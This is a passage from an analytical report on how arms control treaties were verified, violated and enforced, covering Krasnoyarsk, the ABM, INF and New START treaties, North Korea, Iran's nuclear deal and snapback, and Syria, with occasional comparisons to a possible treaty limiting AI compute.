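The evidence is stronger that the Soviet government gave up the radar because it wanted the next treaty. Shevardnadze told parliament that dismantling it would save the ABM Treaty and open the way to an agreement on strategic arms. In his *Arms Control Wonk* analysis, Michael Krepon also writes that Gorbachev "wanted and needed" strategic cuts. Moscow especially wanted the ABM Treaty to survive because Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, aimed to build the kind of defences that the treaty banned. Moscow never got the promise of ten more years, and the United States withdrew from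 the treaty in 2002.

Withholding a future agreement is also an unusually believable punishment, because the United States didn't have to attack anyone, persuade allies or win a vote, and it lost little by waiting. It withheld START but signed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles while the radar was still standing. The link to START made more sense, because a missile defence becomes more valuable as the other side's long-range missiles are cut. The punishment works only if the violator wants the agreement and the punisher is willing to do without it. The United States didn't meet the second condition in the biological case. It signed a treaty on conventional forces in November 1990 and START the following July, while Gorbachev was still denying the biological weapons programme.

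The Soviet Union's desire for a chemical weapons ban did have some effect on its biological weapons, though. The leadership began discussing them in November 1986, well before Pasechnik defected, because it expected the talks on the ban to bring foreign inspectors. It set a timetable for destroying the stockpiles and the filling lines, but the military kept extending it, and advanced research continued. The prospect of inspection led the Soviets to destroy some of the weapons, and with them much of the evidence inspectors might have found.

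The main rival explanation is that Gorbachev's reforms, rather than American pressure, ended the Krasnoyarsk dispute. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* argues that networks of scientists and peace activists influenced Soviet arms policy, and disputes the view that Reagan deserves the credit. One such scientist was the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who accompanied Gorbachev to London in 1984, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). The congressmen's visit to Krasnoyarsk grew out of contacts between Soviet scientists and an American environmental group. These contacts helped to open the site but did less to change the official story, which Velikhov himself repeated when an American interviewer asked him about the radar in 1986.

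Asia Times credits sustained pressure from Reagan and Bush. The sequence of Soviet offers supports this, because Gorbachev had been in power for more than four years before he gave way, and he offered several smaller concessions first. But the Americans had also pressed his predecessors, without result. Suri (2024), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, thinks a persuasive account of those years needs both individual leaders and wider economic and social change. For Krasnoyarsk, the most likely explanation is that the Americans refused to conclude the treaty unless the radar was dismantled, and Gorbachev was the first Soviet leader who wanted the treaty enough to agree.

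A reforming leader wasn't enough, because Gorbachev presided over both violations. He was stronger in 1989 than in 1991, and the radar was a single building he could order demolished. The biological programme depended on officials who controlled what the rest of the government knew about it. Leitenberg says that only four people in the leadership, including Gorbachev, knew everything, and that the foreign minister struggled to get information for his own talks with the Americans.

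Yeltsin had even less reason to defend the programme, since he could blame it on the Soviet Union. He privately told the Americans and British that the Soviet government had lied to them, and he promised to dismiss the generals and officials responsible. He never dismissed them, and he complained that his deputies could not find out what was going on. By 1996, according to Leitenberg, he was telling President Clinton to stop bothering him about it.

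## How the ABM, INF and New START treaties ended

The ABM Treaty lasted almost 13 years after Moscow admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated it, until the United States lawfully withdrew in 2002. Two more treaties between Washington and Moscow have ended since. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of secretly building a banned missile. New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia had openly stopped carrying out much of it in 2023.

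### The United States leaves the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty had an exit clause like the NPT's, but with six months' notice. Finke notes that the departing country had to say which extraordinary events had led it to leave. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001. His government said that hostile states and terrorists were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that the United States needed missile defences the treaty did not allow. Russia had done nothing to cause the withdrawal, but the exit clause did not require the other country to be the cause. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

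Finke argues that governments need a plausible way out of an agreement, because a government that feels trapped is more likely to violate it. This fits the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty fairly well. US officials had warned for months that their planned missile defence tests would soon conflict with the treaty. Without an exit clause, they would probably have had to either cancel the tests or violate the treaty.

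President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads each. START II had never taken effect, so Russia was not abandoning an existing limit, but it could now keep its heaviest missiles. Relations held up well enough that, three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended, Bush and Putin signed a new treaty to cut each country's deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012.

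In March 2018, Putin presented several new weapons that may have been a delayed response to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. They included a glider that manoeuvres on its way to the target, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. He said Russia had built them because the United States left the treaty and ignored Russian objections.

Whether he was right is disputed. The designs support him, since most of these weapons are designed to get around missile defences. Topwar.ru's *Российский ядерный арсенал в 2026 году*, a Russian version of an annual estimate by the American analyst Hans Kristensen and colleagues, says Russian leaders have long believed that American missile defence threatens their ability to retaliate. But it also gives other motives for Russia's modernisation, including parity with the United States and the weakness of Russia's conventional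 forces. The glider grew out of Soviet research in the 1980s, when the ABM Treaty was still in force. The United States also had only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles in 2018, far too few to stop a full Russian attack.

Russian planners could reply that they have to plan for an American first strike that destroys most of their missiles, and for however many interceptors the United States might have in 20 years. The ABM Treaty had addressed the second worry by capping the number of interceptors. Russia would probably have replaced its ageing Soviet missiles anyway, but the American withdrawal gave the more exotic projects a purpose and a public justification. If those projects were a punishment, they came too late to affect the decision to withdraw.

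### Five years of argument about one missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991. Inspectors kept visiting former missile sites and monitoring one factory in each country until May 2001, when the treaty's inspection period ended. After that, each government had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence.

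Russia openly disliked the INF Treaty. In 2007 Putin complained that several countries near Russia had the kinds of missiles the treaty banned, while only Russia and the United States had given them up. Russia could have withdrawn on six months' notice. According to American intelligence, it instead began flight-testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by 2008. Unlike withdrawal, a secret violation let Russia develop the missile while the United States still kept to the ban.

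In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed a country to test a sea- or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land. Russia fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal if nobody knew that both used the same missile, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

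The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. Russia denied that any such missile existed. In late 2017 American officials publicly identified the missile as the 9M729, and Russia then admitted having it but said it could fly only 480 kilometres.

Russia also made accusations. The most substantial concerned an American missile defence base in Romania, which used a type of launcher that warships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States answered that the base's launchers lacked the equipment to fire Tomahawks. Inspections might have helped with this complaint, but by then nobody had the right to carry them out.

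Before leaving the INF Treaty, the American government called two meetings of the treaty's compliance commission, in 2016 and 2017, and sanctioned two Russian companies that had worked on the missile. It also began research on its own ground-launched missile, which the treaty allowed as long as nobody tested it. None of this changed Russia's position. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, Washington could withhold a treaty that Gorbachev wanted. By late 2014 it had no comparable treaty to withhold, and it had already sanctioned Russia over the seizure of Crimea. Washington also kept much of its evidence secret, and NATO's foreign ministers did not jointly declare Russia in violation until December 2018.

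In January 2019 Russia displayed the launch canister of its 9M729 missile to foreign officers and journalists. American officials did not attend, because a static display could not show the missile's range. On 2 February the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty and immediately stopped observing it. Russia suspended the treaty the same day, and it ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States fired a Tomahawk from a ground launcher, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres. The launcher belonged to the same family that Russia had complained about, which showed that the complaint was plausible.

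Critics of the withdrawal thought it let Russia openly deploy the missiles it had been hiding and blame the United States for ending the treaty. Defenders replied that only the United States was still obeying the ban. They also pointed to China, which had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of the banned missiles within range of American bases. The United States therefore withdrew partly in response to Russia and partly because China had given it a reason to want such missiles itself.

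Putin promised in 2019 that Russia would not deploy intermediate-range missiles where the United States had not done so first. NATO did not believe him, because it thought Russia had already deployed the 9M729 missile. In 2020 Putin offered mutual inspections of the 9M729s in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and of the American missile defence bases in Europe, but NATO did not accept.

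The United States sent a Tomahawk missile launcher to the Philippines in April 2024, almost five years after it became free to deploy one. That November, Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025 Russia said it no longer felt bound by its moratorium, and by the end of the year it said it had deployed Oreshniks in Belarus. Both countries now have missiles deployed that the treaty would have banned.

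### New START loses its inspectors and then its data

New START took effect in 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The limits did not cover most shorter-range nuclear weapons, but according to the Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, the Obama administration was comfortable with them because the United States and its allies had much stronger conventional forces at the time. The administration also hoped that other nuclear powers would follow its example.

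The United States and Russia halted New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They extended the treaty by five years in February 2021, the only extension it allowed, but never restarted the inspections. In August 2022, six months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia said it would not admit American inspectors. It claimed that Western sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from travelling to the United States. The State Department denied this and in January 2023 reported that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and a meeting of the treaty's commission. The report did not find that Russia had exceeded the treaty's limits.

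Putin suspended Russia's participation three weeks later. He said the United States could not expect to inspect Russian nuclear sites while it helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. New START had no clause allowing suspension, so in this report's terms the suspension was an open breach. It was a partial one, because Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded in stages.

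| Obligation | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023 |
| Twice-yearly data on forces | Withheld from March 2023 | Withheld from March 2023 |
| Notices when missiles or launchers moved | Stopped after the suspension | Stopped in June 2023 |
| Data from missile test flights | Stopped after the suspension | Stopped in June 2023 |
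| Numerical limits | Promised to keep them | Promised to keep them |

The American government described its measures as proportionate and reversible. It wanted Russia to lose the benefits of transparency without giving either side an excuse to add warheads. Both countries kept notifying each other of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

The countermeasures did not bring the inspectors back, and after four years without inspections, American intelligence could rule out a large Russian violation but not a small one. The American compliance report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, said Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, the government still had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded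 the limits on a large scale.

Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, thinks even this was too much to tolerate. In *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (2026), he argues that Russia had been violating the treaty for years and that extending its limits without any verification would have been a mistake. The missing inspections are a good reason to distrust Russian promises, but they don't show that Russia gained a military advantage, and a few warheads above the 1,550 limit would hardly have given it one.

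### February 2026 and after

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called it a badly negotiated deal that was "being grossly violated" and asked for a better one, in a statement reproduced by NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said a better treaty would have to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones that New START left out, and deal with China's growing arsenal.

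Russia gives a different explanation. Its envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, told Russian state media in July that Washington had let New START expire because it wanted to use its spare nuclear capacity, according to Sputnik's *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026). DiNanno had mentioned that capacity in his speech and said the president could order its use.

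Some restraint continued without a treaty. Liang reports that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov promised on 11 February that Russia would observe the old limits "only as long as" the United States did. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had also discussed a six-month informal understanding, which Russia confirmed and American officials did not. It would have ended in August. In October the Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote in *Садитесь, тройка!* that, for the first time since the 1970s, the two countries had no arms control treaties, tacit understandings or negotiations.

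The United States has prepared to add weapons but does not appear to have decided to. Each of its 400 Minuteman III missiles carries one warhead, and TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reported that the Air Force was ready to load more if ordered. It could also make the 30 B-52 bombers that now carry only conventional weapons able to carry nuclear ones again. In *Напоминание триады*, from the radio service NSN, the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich said he expected an American build-up but no decision had been made. On 28 October, Balzer (2026) was still arguing in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the Trump administration would be right to add warheads.

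American nuclear planning may even be moving the other way. Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes a Pentagon review that would have the United States rely more on short-range nuclear weapons and put less emphasis on being able to destroy an enemy's long-range forces. This shift could weaken the case for more long-range warheads, although it would bring other dangers.

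Kristensen and colleagues estimated that Russia had about 1,796 deployed long-range warheads in March 2026 and another 810 in storage. This doesn't prove that Russia broke the treaty's limit, because the estimate includes about 200 weapons at bomber bases, while the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. They also found that Russia's modernisation was well behind schedule.

The presidents of the United States, Russia and China discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to "conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement included no steps towards limits. Trump said China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if it stopped its build-up. Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and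 Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

There are modest proposals for what might come next. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers. *From declaration to feasibility*, from the European think tank ECFR, suggests that China might accept a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, since it is unlikely to exceed that number anyway. Such an agreement would be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, which might make it easier to keep.

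### Stopping compliance as a punishment

If one party commits a serious breach of a two-party treaty, international law allows the other to suspend or end it. The threat to do so is believable because the injured country can act alone, but carrying it out usually removes the limit that country wanted to keep. The United States wanted Russia to destroy its 9M729 missiles, but once the INF Treaty ended in August 2019, Russia had no legal obligation to do so. Similarly, Russia wanted a ceiling on American missile defences, and abandoning START II did not restore it.

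The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, ended in the same way but more slowly. Its members destroyed or converted more than 52,000 weapons by 1995. Russia suspended the treaty in 2007, complaining that NATO countries would not ratify an updated version. They were refusing because Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. The United States and its allies kept to the limits for another sixteen years, though they stopped giving Russia their treaty data in 2011. This did not persuade Russia to return, and it withdrew altogether in November 2023. The United States and its allies suspended the treaty the same day.

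The remedy is also weak when the injured country isn't ready to do what the treaty had prohibited. Russia had been testing the 9M729 for about 11 years by the time the United States could legally test an equivalent, and the first American deployment came almost five years after that. A government that expects such a slow response may not be strongly deterred.

Yet the ABM Treaty lasted 30 years and the INF Treaty 31. Each side's deployed long-range warheads fell from more than 10,000 in 1990 to about 1,550, and stayed near that number for almost three years after Russia suspended New START. On a more favourable reading, the limits held because each side could respond to the other in kind and neither could quickly gain a decisive lead. In the repeated game described earlier, patient governments comply under these conditions.

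The numbers support this for long-range warheads. A Minuteman III can carry up to three warheads, so the United States could add at most 800 to its 400 missiles, which now carry one each. Russia has a similar number of warheads in storage. Liang reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators in February that Russia might add warheads faster. But even if Russia were temporarily ahead, it would face American submarines at sea that it could not find and destroy.

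This reading fits the INF Treaty less well, because Russia cheated even though the United States could respond in kind. It may also overstate the effect of reciprocity, since for much of this time neither government badly wanted more weapons. The New START limits suited the United States in 2010, as the Atlantic Council explains, but became a burden once China began expanding its arsenal. Retaliation between the United States and Russia could not restrain China, which never joined the treaty.

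After Russia suspended New START, the United States withheld information in response but kept to the treaty's limits, which makes its response the most useful precedent for a compute limit. Both sides could still count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite. But Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms control negotiator, thought that continuing the limits without inspections would be largely symbolic, according to SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. An AI treaty would lose more if its members stopped sharing data, because satellites can't measure training runs.

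Responding in kind would also be less equal. Finke assumes that American AI models are about seven months ahead of China's. If the United States broke the limit, China might need most of a year just to match the model the United States started with. Finke therefore expects that a major power would keep to the agreement mainly to protect its reputation, unless the parties can switch off each other's computing. Concern for reputation did not keep the United States in the ABM Treaty or Russia within the limits of the INF Treaty.

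## Inspectors' findings before a divided Security Council: North Korea, Iran and Syria

When Washington and Moscow accused each other of breaking their treaties, no higher body could settle the matter. But the UN Security Council can punish weaker states if its permanent members agree. North Korea, Iran and Syria all came before the Council over nuclear or chemical weapons. The evidence against them was mostly good, but the outcome depended on the United States, Russia and China, which sometimes protected the violator and sometimes broke the agreement themselves.

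### North Korea is caught early and punished late

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let IAEA inspectors in until 1992. It told them it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. The inspectors wiped surfaces in the separation plant with cloths and had laboratories analyse the dust. Plutonium slowly turns into americium, so the proportion of americium shows how long ago someone purified it. The samples pointed to several rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991, which meant North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. The inspectors could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites where American satellite pictures suggested hidden waste.

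The inspectors had needed about nine months to catch North Korea. The Security Council took another 13 years to punish it.

North Korea refused the inspection and in March gave three months' notice that it was leaving the NPT. In May the Council asked it to reconsider, with China abstaining, and imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In 1994, after a crisis in which the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor, North Korea agreed to freeze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

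For the next eight years inspectors watched the closed plants and about 8,000 used fuel rods that held enough plutonium for several bombs, which delayed North Korea's weapons program. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of working secretly on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, and the oil shipments soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would be out of the NPT the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. The other members never formally decided whether the notice from 1993 still counted.

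The IAEA reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003. China supplied much of the country's food and fuel, and it feared a collapse on its border more than a small arsenal. It opposed sanctions, as did Russia, and the Council did nothing until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. All 15 members voted for sanctions within five days of the test. Nobody knows whether sanctions would have worked in 2003, but the Council let almost four years pass between North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty and its first test.

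China and Russia later voted for much heavier sanctions. By the end of 2017, after six nuclear tests, the Council had banned North Korea's coal exports and capped its imports of refined oil. North Korea absorbed the losses, in Iklé's sense, and kept its weapons.

Russia's interests changed after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and began using North Korean shells and missiles, which the sanctions prohibited. On 28 March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had reported on sanctions violations since 2009. The panel's last report had confirmed several violations by Russia, according to *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026). The sanctions are still law, and Russia can't repeal them alone, but its single veto was enough to end the panel's monitoring. In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own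 monitoring team outside the UN.

### The United States leaves a deal that Iran was keeping

The Security Council began imposing sanctions on Iran in 2006 over its uranium enrichment. The United States and Israel also sabotaged some of Iran's centrifuges with a computer worm called Stuxnet. In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, usually known as the Iran nuclear deal, with the Council's five permanent members and Germany. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, and promised to enrich to no more than 3.67%, far below the 90% or so that weapons need. Its breakout time, the time it would need to make enough uranium for one bomb, rose from two or three months to about a year.

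The IAEA reported repeatedly that Iran was keeping its commitments under the nuclear deal, and the Trump administration certified this twice in 2017. On 8 May 2018 Trump left the deal anyway. He objected that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its allies in the region. A week earlier, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had presented stolen Iranian files on past weapons research. David Makovsky, an American scholar of the Middle East, argued that these files showed Iran had not disclosed everything and so was not in compliance. The files gave fair reason to distrust Iran's account of its past but did not show that it was exceeding the limits on enrichment.

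The deal was a political commitment with no exit clause, so the American departure was closer to an open breach than to a lawful withdrawal, although American lawyers could reply that a political commitment isn't legally binding.

No country punished the United States. The European Union made it illegal for European companies to obey the American sanctions. Britain, France and Germany set up a company to handle trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction. Most companies left Iran because they did not want to lose access to the American market. The United States could therefore stop complying with the deal and also deprive Iran of most of what the other parties had promised, which few violators can do.

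Iran's only remedy under the deal was to stop complying too. It waited a year for Europe to make up the lost trade, then began exceeding the deal's limits in steps it announced. It passed the limit on its uranium stockpile in July 2019, began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and reached 60% that April. In February 2021 it also ended the additional inspections it had accepted under the deal. These steps put pressure on Europe and gave Iran something to bargain with, but they did not bring the United States back into the deal.

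Lippitz and Strait's model helps explain why the American exit did so much damage. With the same illustrative values as before, and a 90% chance that the other side acts against cheating, a state does better by complying only if it believes it has at least a 47% chance of being left alone when it complies. After May 2018, Iran had little reason to think the chance was that high. The inspectors could confirm that Iran was complying, but they could not make Washington keep its side of the deal.

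### How snapback worked around the veto

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal had faced the risk that if the Security Council lifted its sanctions and Iran later cheated, Russia or China could veto any attempt to restore them. They kept the veto, which Baruch had tried to abolish, but changed the question the Council would vote on.

Their solution became known as snapback. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a briefing from a research group that follows the Council, describes the procedure:

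1. A participant in the deal that thinks Iran is seriously failing to keep its commitments complains to a commission of the participants, which has up to 35 days to resolve the dispute.
2. If that fails, the participant notifies the Security Council, and a 30-day clock starts.
3. The Council must vote on a resolution to *continue* the relief from sanctions. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
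4. The resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.
5. If the Council hasn't adopted it by the end of the 30 days, all the old sanctions return automatically.

Under snapback, Russia could protect Iran only by winning nine votes and persuading the United States, Britain and France not to use their vetoes. Any one of those three could restore the sanctions on its own. Just Security, a legal forum, calls this a "veto-proof path".

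The two stages could take up to 65 days. In the opening example, where a forbidden training run will finish in ten weeks, the sanctions would return less than a week before the run ended. Snapback worked only against Iran, and the right to use it expired on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. The deal contained no automatic penalty for a major power that stopped keeping its promises.

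The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal. According to International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, American diplomats lobbied Indonesia and Niger, which held the Council's presidency that August and September, to propose a resolution continuing the sanctions relief so that Washington could veto it. Neither country proposed one. Most of the Council held that a country that had left the deal could no longer use its procedures. Washington declared the sanctions restored, but almost everyone else carried on as if they were not. Nobody had cast a veto, but an automatic penalty still works only if other governments agree that it was triggered properly.

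### The sanctions return and two permanent members ignore them

By the summer of 2025 Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the deal's limit. In June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany then offered to extend the deadline for using snapback if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Otherwise they would trigger the procedure by the end of August, in time to finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October.

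France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran was not meeting its commitments. On 19 September, a resolution to continue Iran's sanctions relief got four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, with nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the return of sanctions by six months failed by the same margin, as Security Council Report recorded. Both resolutions failed without a Western veto, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

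Russia and China called the procedure null and void. They argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use it by failing to deliver the trade Iran was promised and by keeping some sanctions. Russia added that the Europeans had skipped the 35-day stage, which they had opened in 2020 and then suspended. The complaint about trade has some merit, since Iran got much less than it had bargained for. But the Europeans, unlike the United States in 2020, had never left the deal, and most of the Council accepted that they could act.

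Snapback restored the sanctions automatically, but carrying them out required many further decisions. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) and The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) describe what happened to each decision.

| Decision | What it required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the sanctions | Nothing, unless the Council voted to continue the relief | Restored in September 2025 |
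| Choosing a chair for the sanctions committee | Agreement among Council members | Still no chair a year later |
| Approving the committee's reports | Consensus in the committee | Blocked by Russia and China |
| Appointing eight experts to monitor violations | Consensus in the committee | Blocked by Russia and China |
| Extending the expert panel's mandate | A Council resolution, open to veto | Vetoed by Russia and China on 17 September 2026, despite 11 votes in favour |
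| Discussing the subject at all | A procedural vote, with no veto | Carried in March 2026, 11 to 2 |

The dispute over Iran also kept the Council from agreeing on who would lead any of its committees in 2026, and by August this was the longest such delay in its history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

Russia may also have had a more direct interest in avoiding scrutiny. The United States says Russia violated the restored resolutions by buying ballistic missiles from Iran and, in January 2026, delivering attack helicopters to it. VOA reported these claims, which come from a government at war with Iran. The expert panel would have been the natural body to check them. The United States now wants a monitoring panel outside the UN, like the one it has for North Korea.

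Britain insists that the sanctions remain "fully in force" and bind every country, and some governments act as if they do. In the first nine months the committee received 13 requests for exemptions from the freeze on Iranian assets, which would be pointless if the freeze had no effect. Snapback gave the countries that wanted to punish Iran a legal basis that Russia could not remove. But it could not make Russia and China apply the sanctions, and they are among the countries whose trade and weapons Iran most needs.

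An AI treaty could copy the idea by making some benefit, such as access to chips, lapse unless the parties vote to continue it. This would address both delay and vetoes by a violator's protector. But if the violator were the United States or China, its trading partners would still have to carry out the penalty, and many would have as much to lose as European companies did in 2018.

### What inspectors can see after the bombing

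Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA board's finding. According to Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), inspectors had been due that day to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had just declared. The United States joined on 22 June and bombed three sites, including an enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. The fighting lasted 12 days. Iran's parliament then suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

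In September Iran agreed in Cairo on a way to bring the inspectors back. Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran cancelled the agreement after the IAEA's board passed a resolution in November urging it to comply. Iran still allowed some visits, and by February 2026 inspectors had been to every undamaged nuclear facility at least once since the bombing. They had not been to any of the damaged ones and could not confirm whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium.

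On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and their targets included nuclear sites. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. A ceasefire began on 7 April. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum giving them 60 days to reach a nuclear agreement. Vice President JD Vance announced that inspectors would return, but Iran's foreign ministry said it would deal with the agency only within its existing obligations and its own laws, according to The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Fighting resumed over the summer, and the memorandum expired on 17 August without a deal.

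In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council, its first referral of Iran in 20 years. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reports that China and Russia voted no. Board members have no veto, so the two could not stop the referral, but in the Council they maintain that the Iranian matter is closed. In November Trump said the United States did not need a deal. At the start of December Qatar was still trying to revive the US-Iran talks, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

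Inspectors have recently been able to visit only one Iranian facility, the Bushehr power station. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* contrasts this access with how little they know about everything else. Their last estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, from June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. They have seen regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels where they think Iran keeps much of this uranium. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, told reporters on 18 November that he could not say where the material was or what had happened to it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Iran has not told the agency exactly where the new Isfahan plant is.

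Iran says that inspections can't resume while the United States threatens to bomb its facilities. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suggested that the agency probably wanted to see the damaged sites to judge how well the American weapons had worked. This is a convenient excuse for a government that may be hiding uranium, but it also fits the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which information that would prove compliance would also help an attacker. An American diplomat replied that inspectors had kept working in Ukraine throughout a worse war. But Ukraine wants them there, and their visits don't tell Russia where to find anything hidden.

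Trump says he is "totally convinced" that the strikes on Iran were necessary. Iran's uranium stockpile had been growing for years while inspectors could only measure and report on the programme, and the strikes damaged its plants. Much of the uranium probably survived, though. Inspectors could previously estimate the stockpile to the nearest hundred grams, but the strikes deprived the outside world of most of its knowledge of the programme. The French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 had a similar effect on inspections in Germany. If Iran now decides to build a bomb in secret, other governments will have to rely on spies and satellites to notice.

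### Syria gives up the weapons it declared

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. President Barack Obama threatened to bomb Syria, whose president, Bashar al-Assad, was an ally of Russia. Within a month, the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed on a plan for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrender its stocks, which Assad accepted. The deal let Obama avoid a strike that Congress and the public did not want, and let Russia protect its ally from bombing.

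Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW inspectors supervised the destruction of its production equipment within weeks, during a civil war. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the chemicals out, with Russian and Chinese warships helping to escort them, and an American ship neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea. The last of the declared stock had left Syria by June 2014. No inspectorate has done much better with a hostile government, and the inspectors achieved this because the United States and Russia both wanted it.

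Syria's declaration was incomplete, and the government amended it more than a dozen times as inspectors found traces of chemicals that it could not explain. Syrian forces also began dropping barrels of chlorine on rebel towns in 2014. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical that any country may possess, so destroying the declared weapons did nothing to prevent these attacks.

At first, OPCW investigators could report that a chemical weapon had been used but not who had used it. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify those responsible. Its investigators blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard agent. In October 2017 they also blamed the government for a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun that April. Part of their evidence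 was that the sarin contained the same unusual impurities as samples of Syria's sarin ingredients that chemists had kept from the disarmament operation in 2014.

Russia had a reasonable complaint about this investigation, since the team had never visited Khan Shaykhun, which rebels held, and had relied on samples that others collected. But Russia went beyond asking for better methods and vetoed three attempts to extend the investigation in less than four weeks, the first before the team had delivered its findings on Khan Shaykhun. The investigation ended in November 2017.

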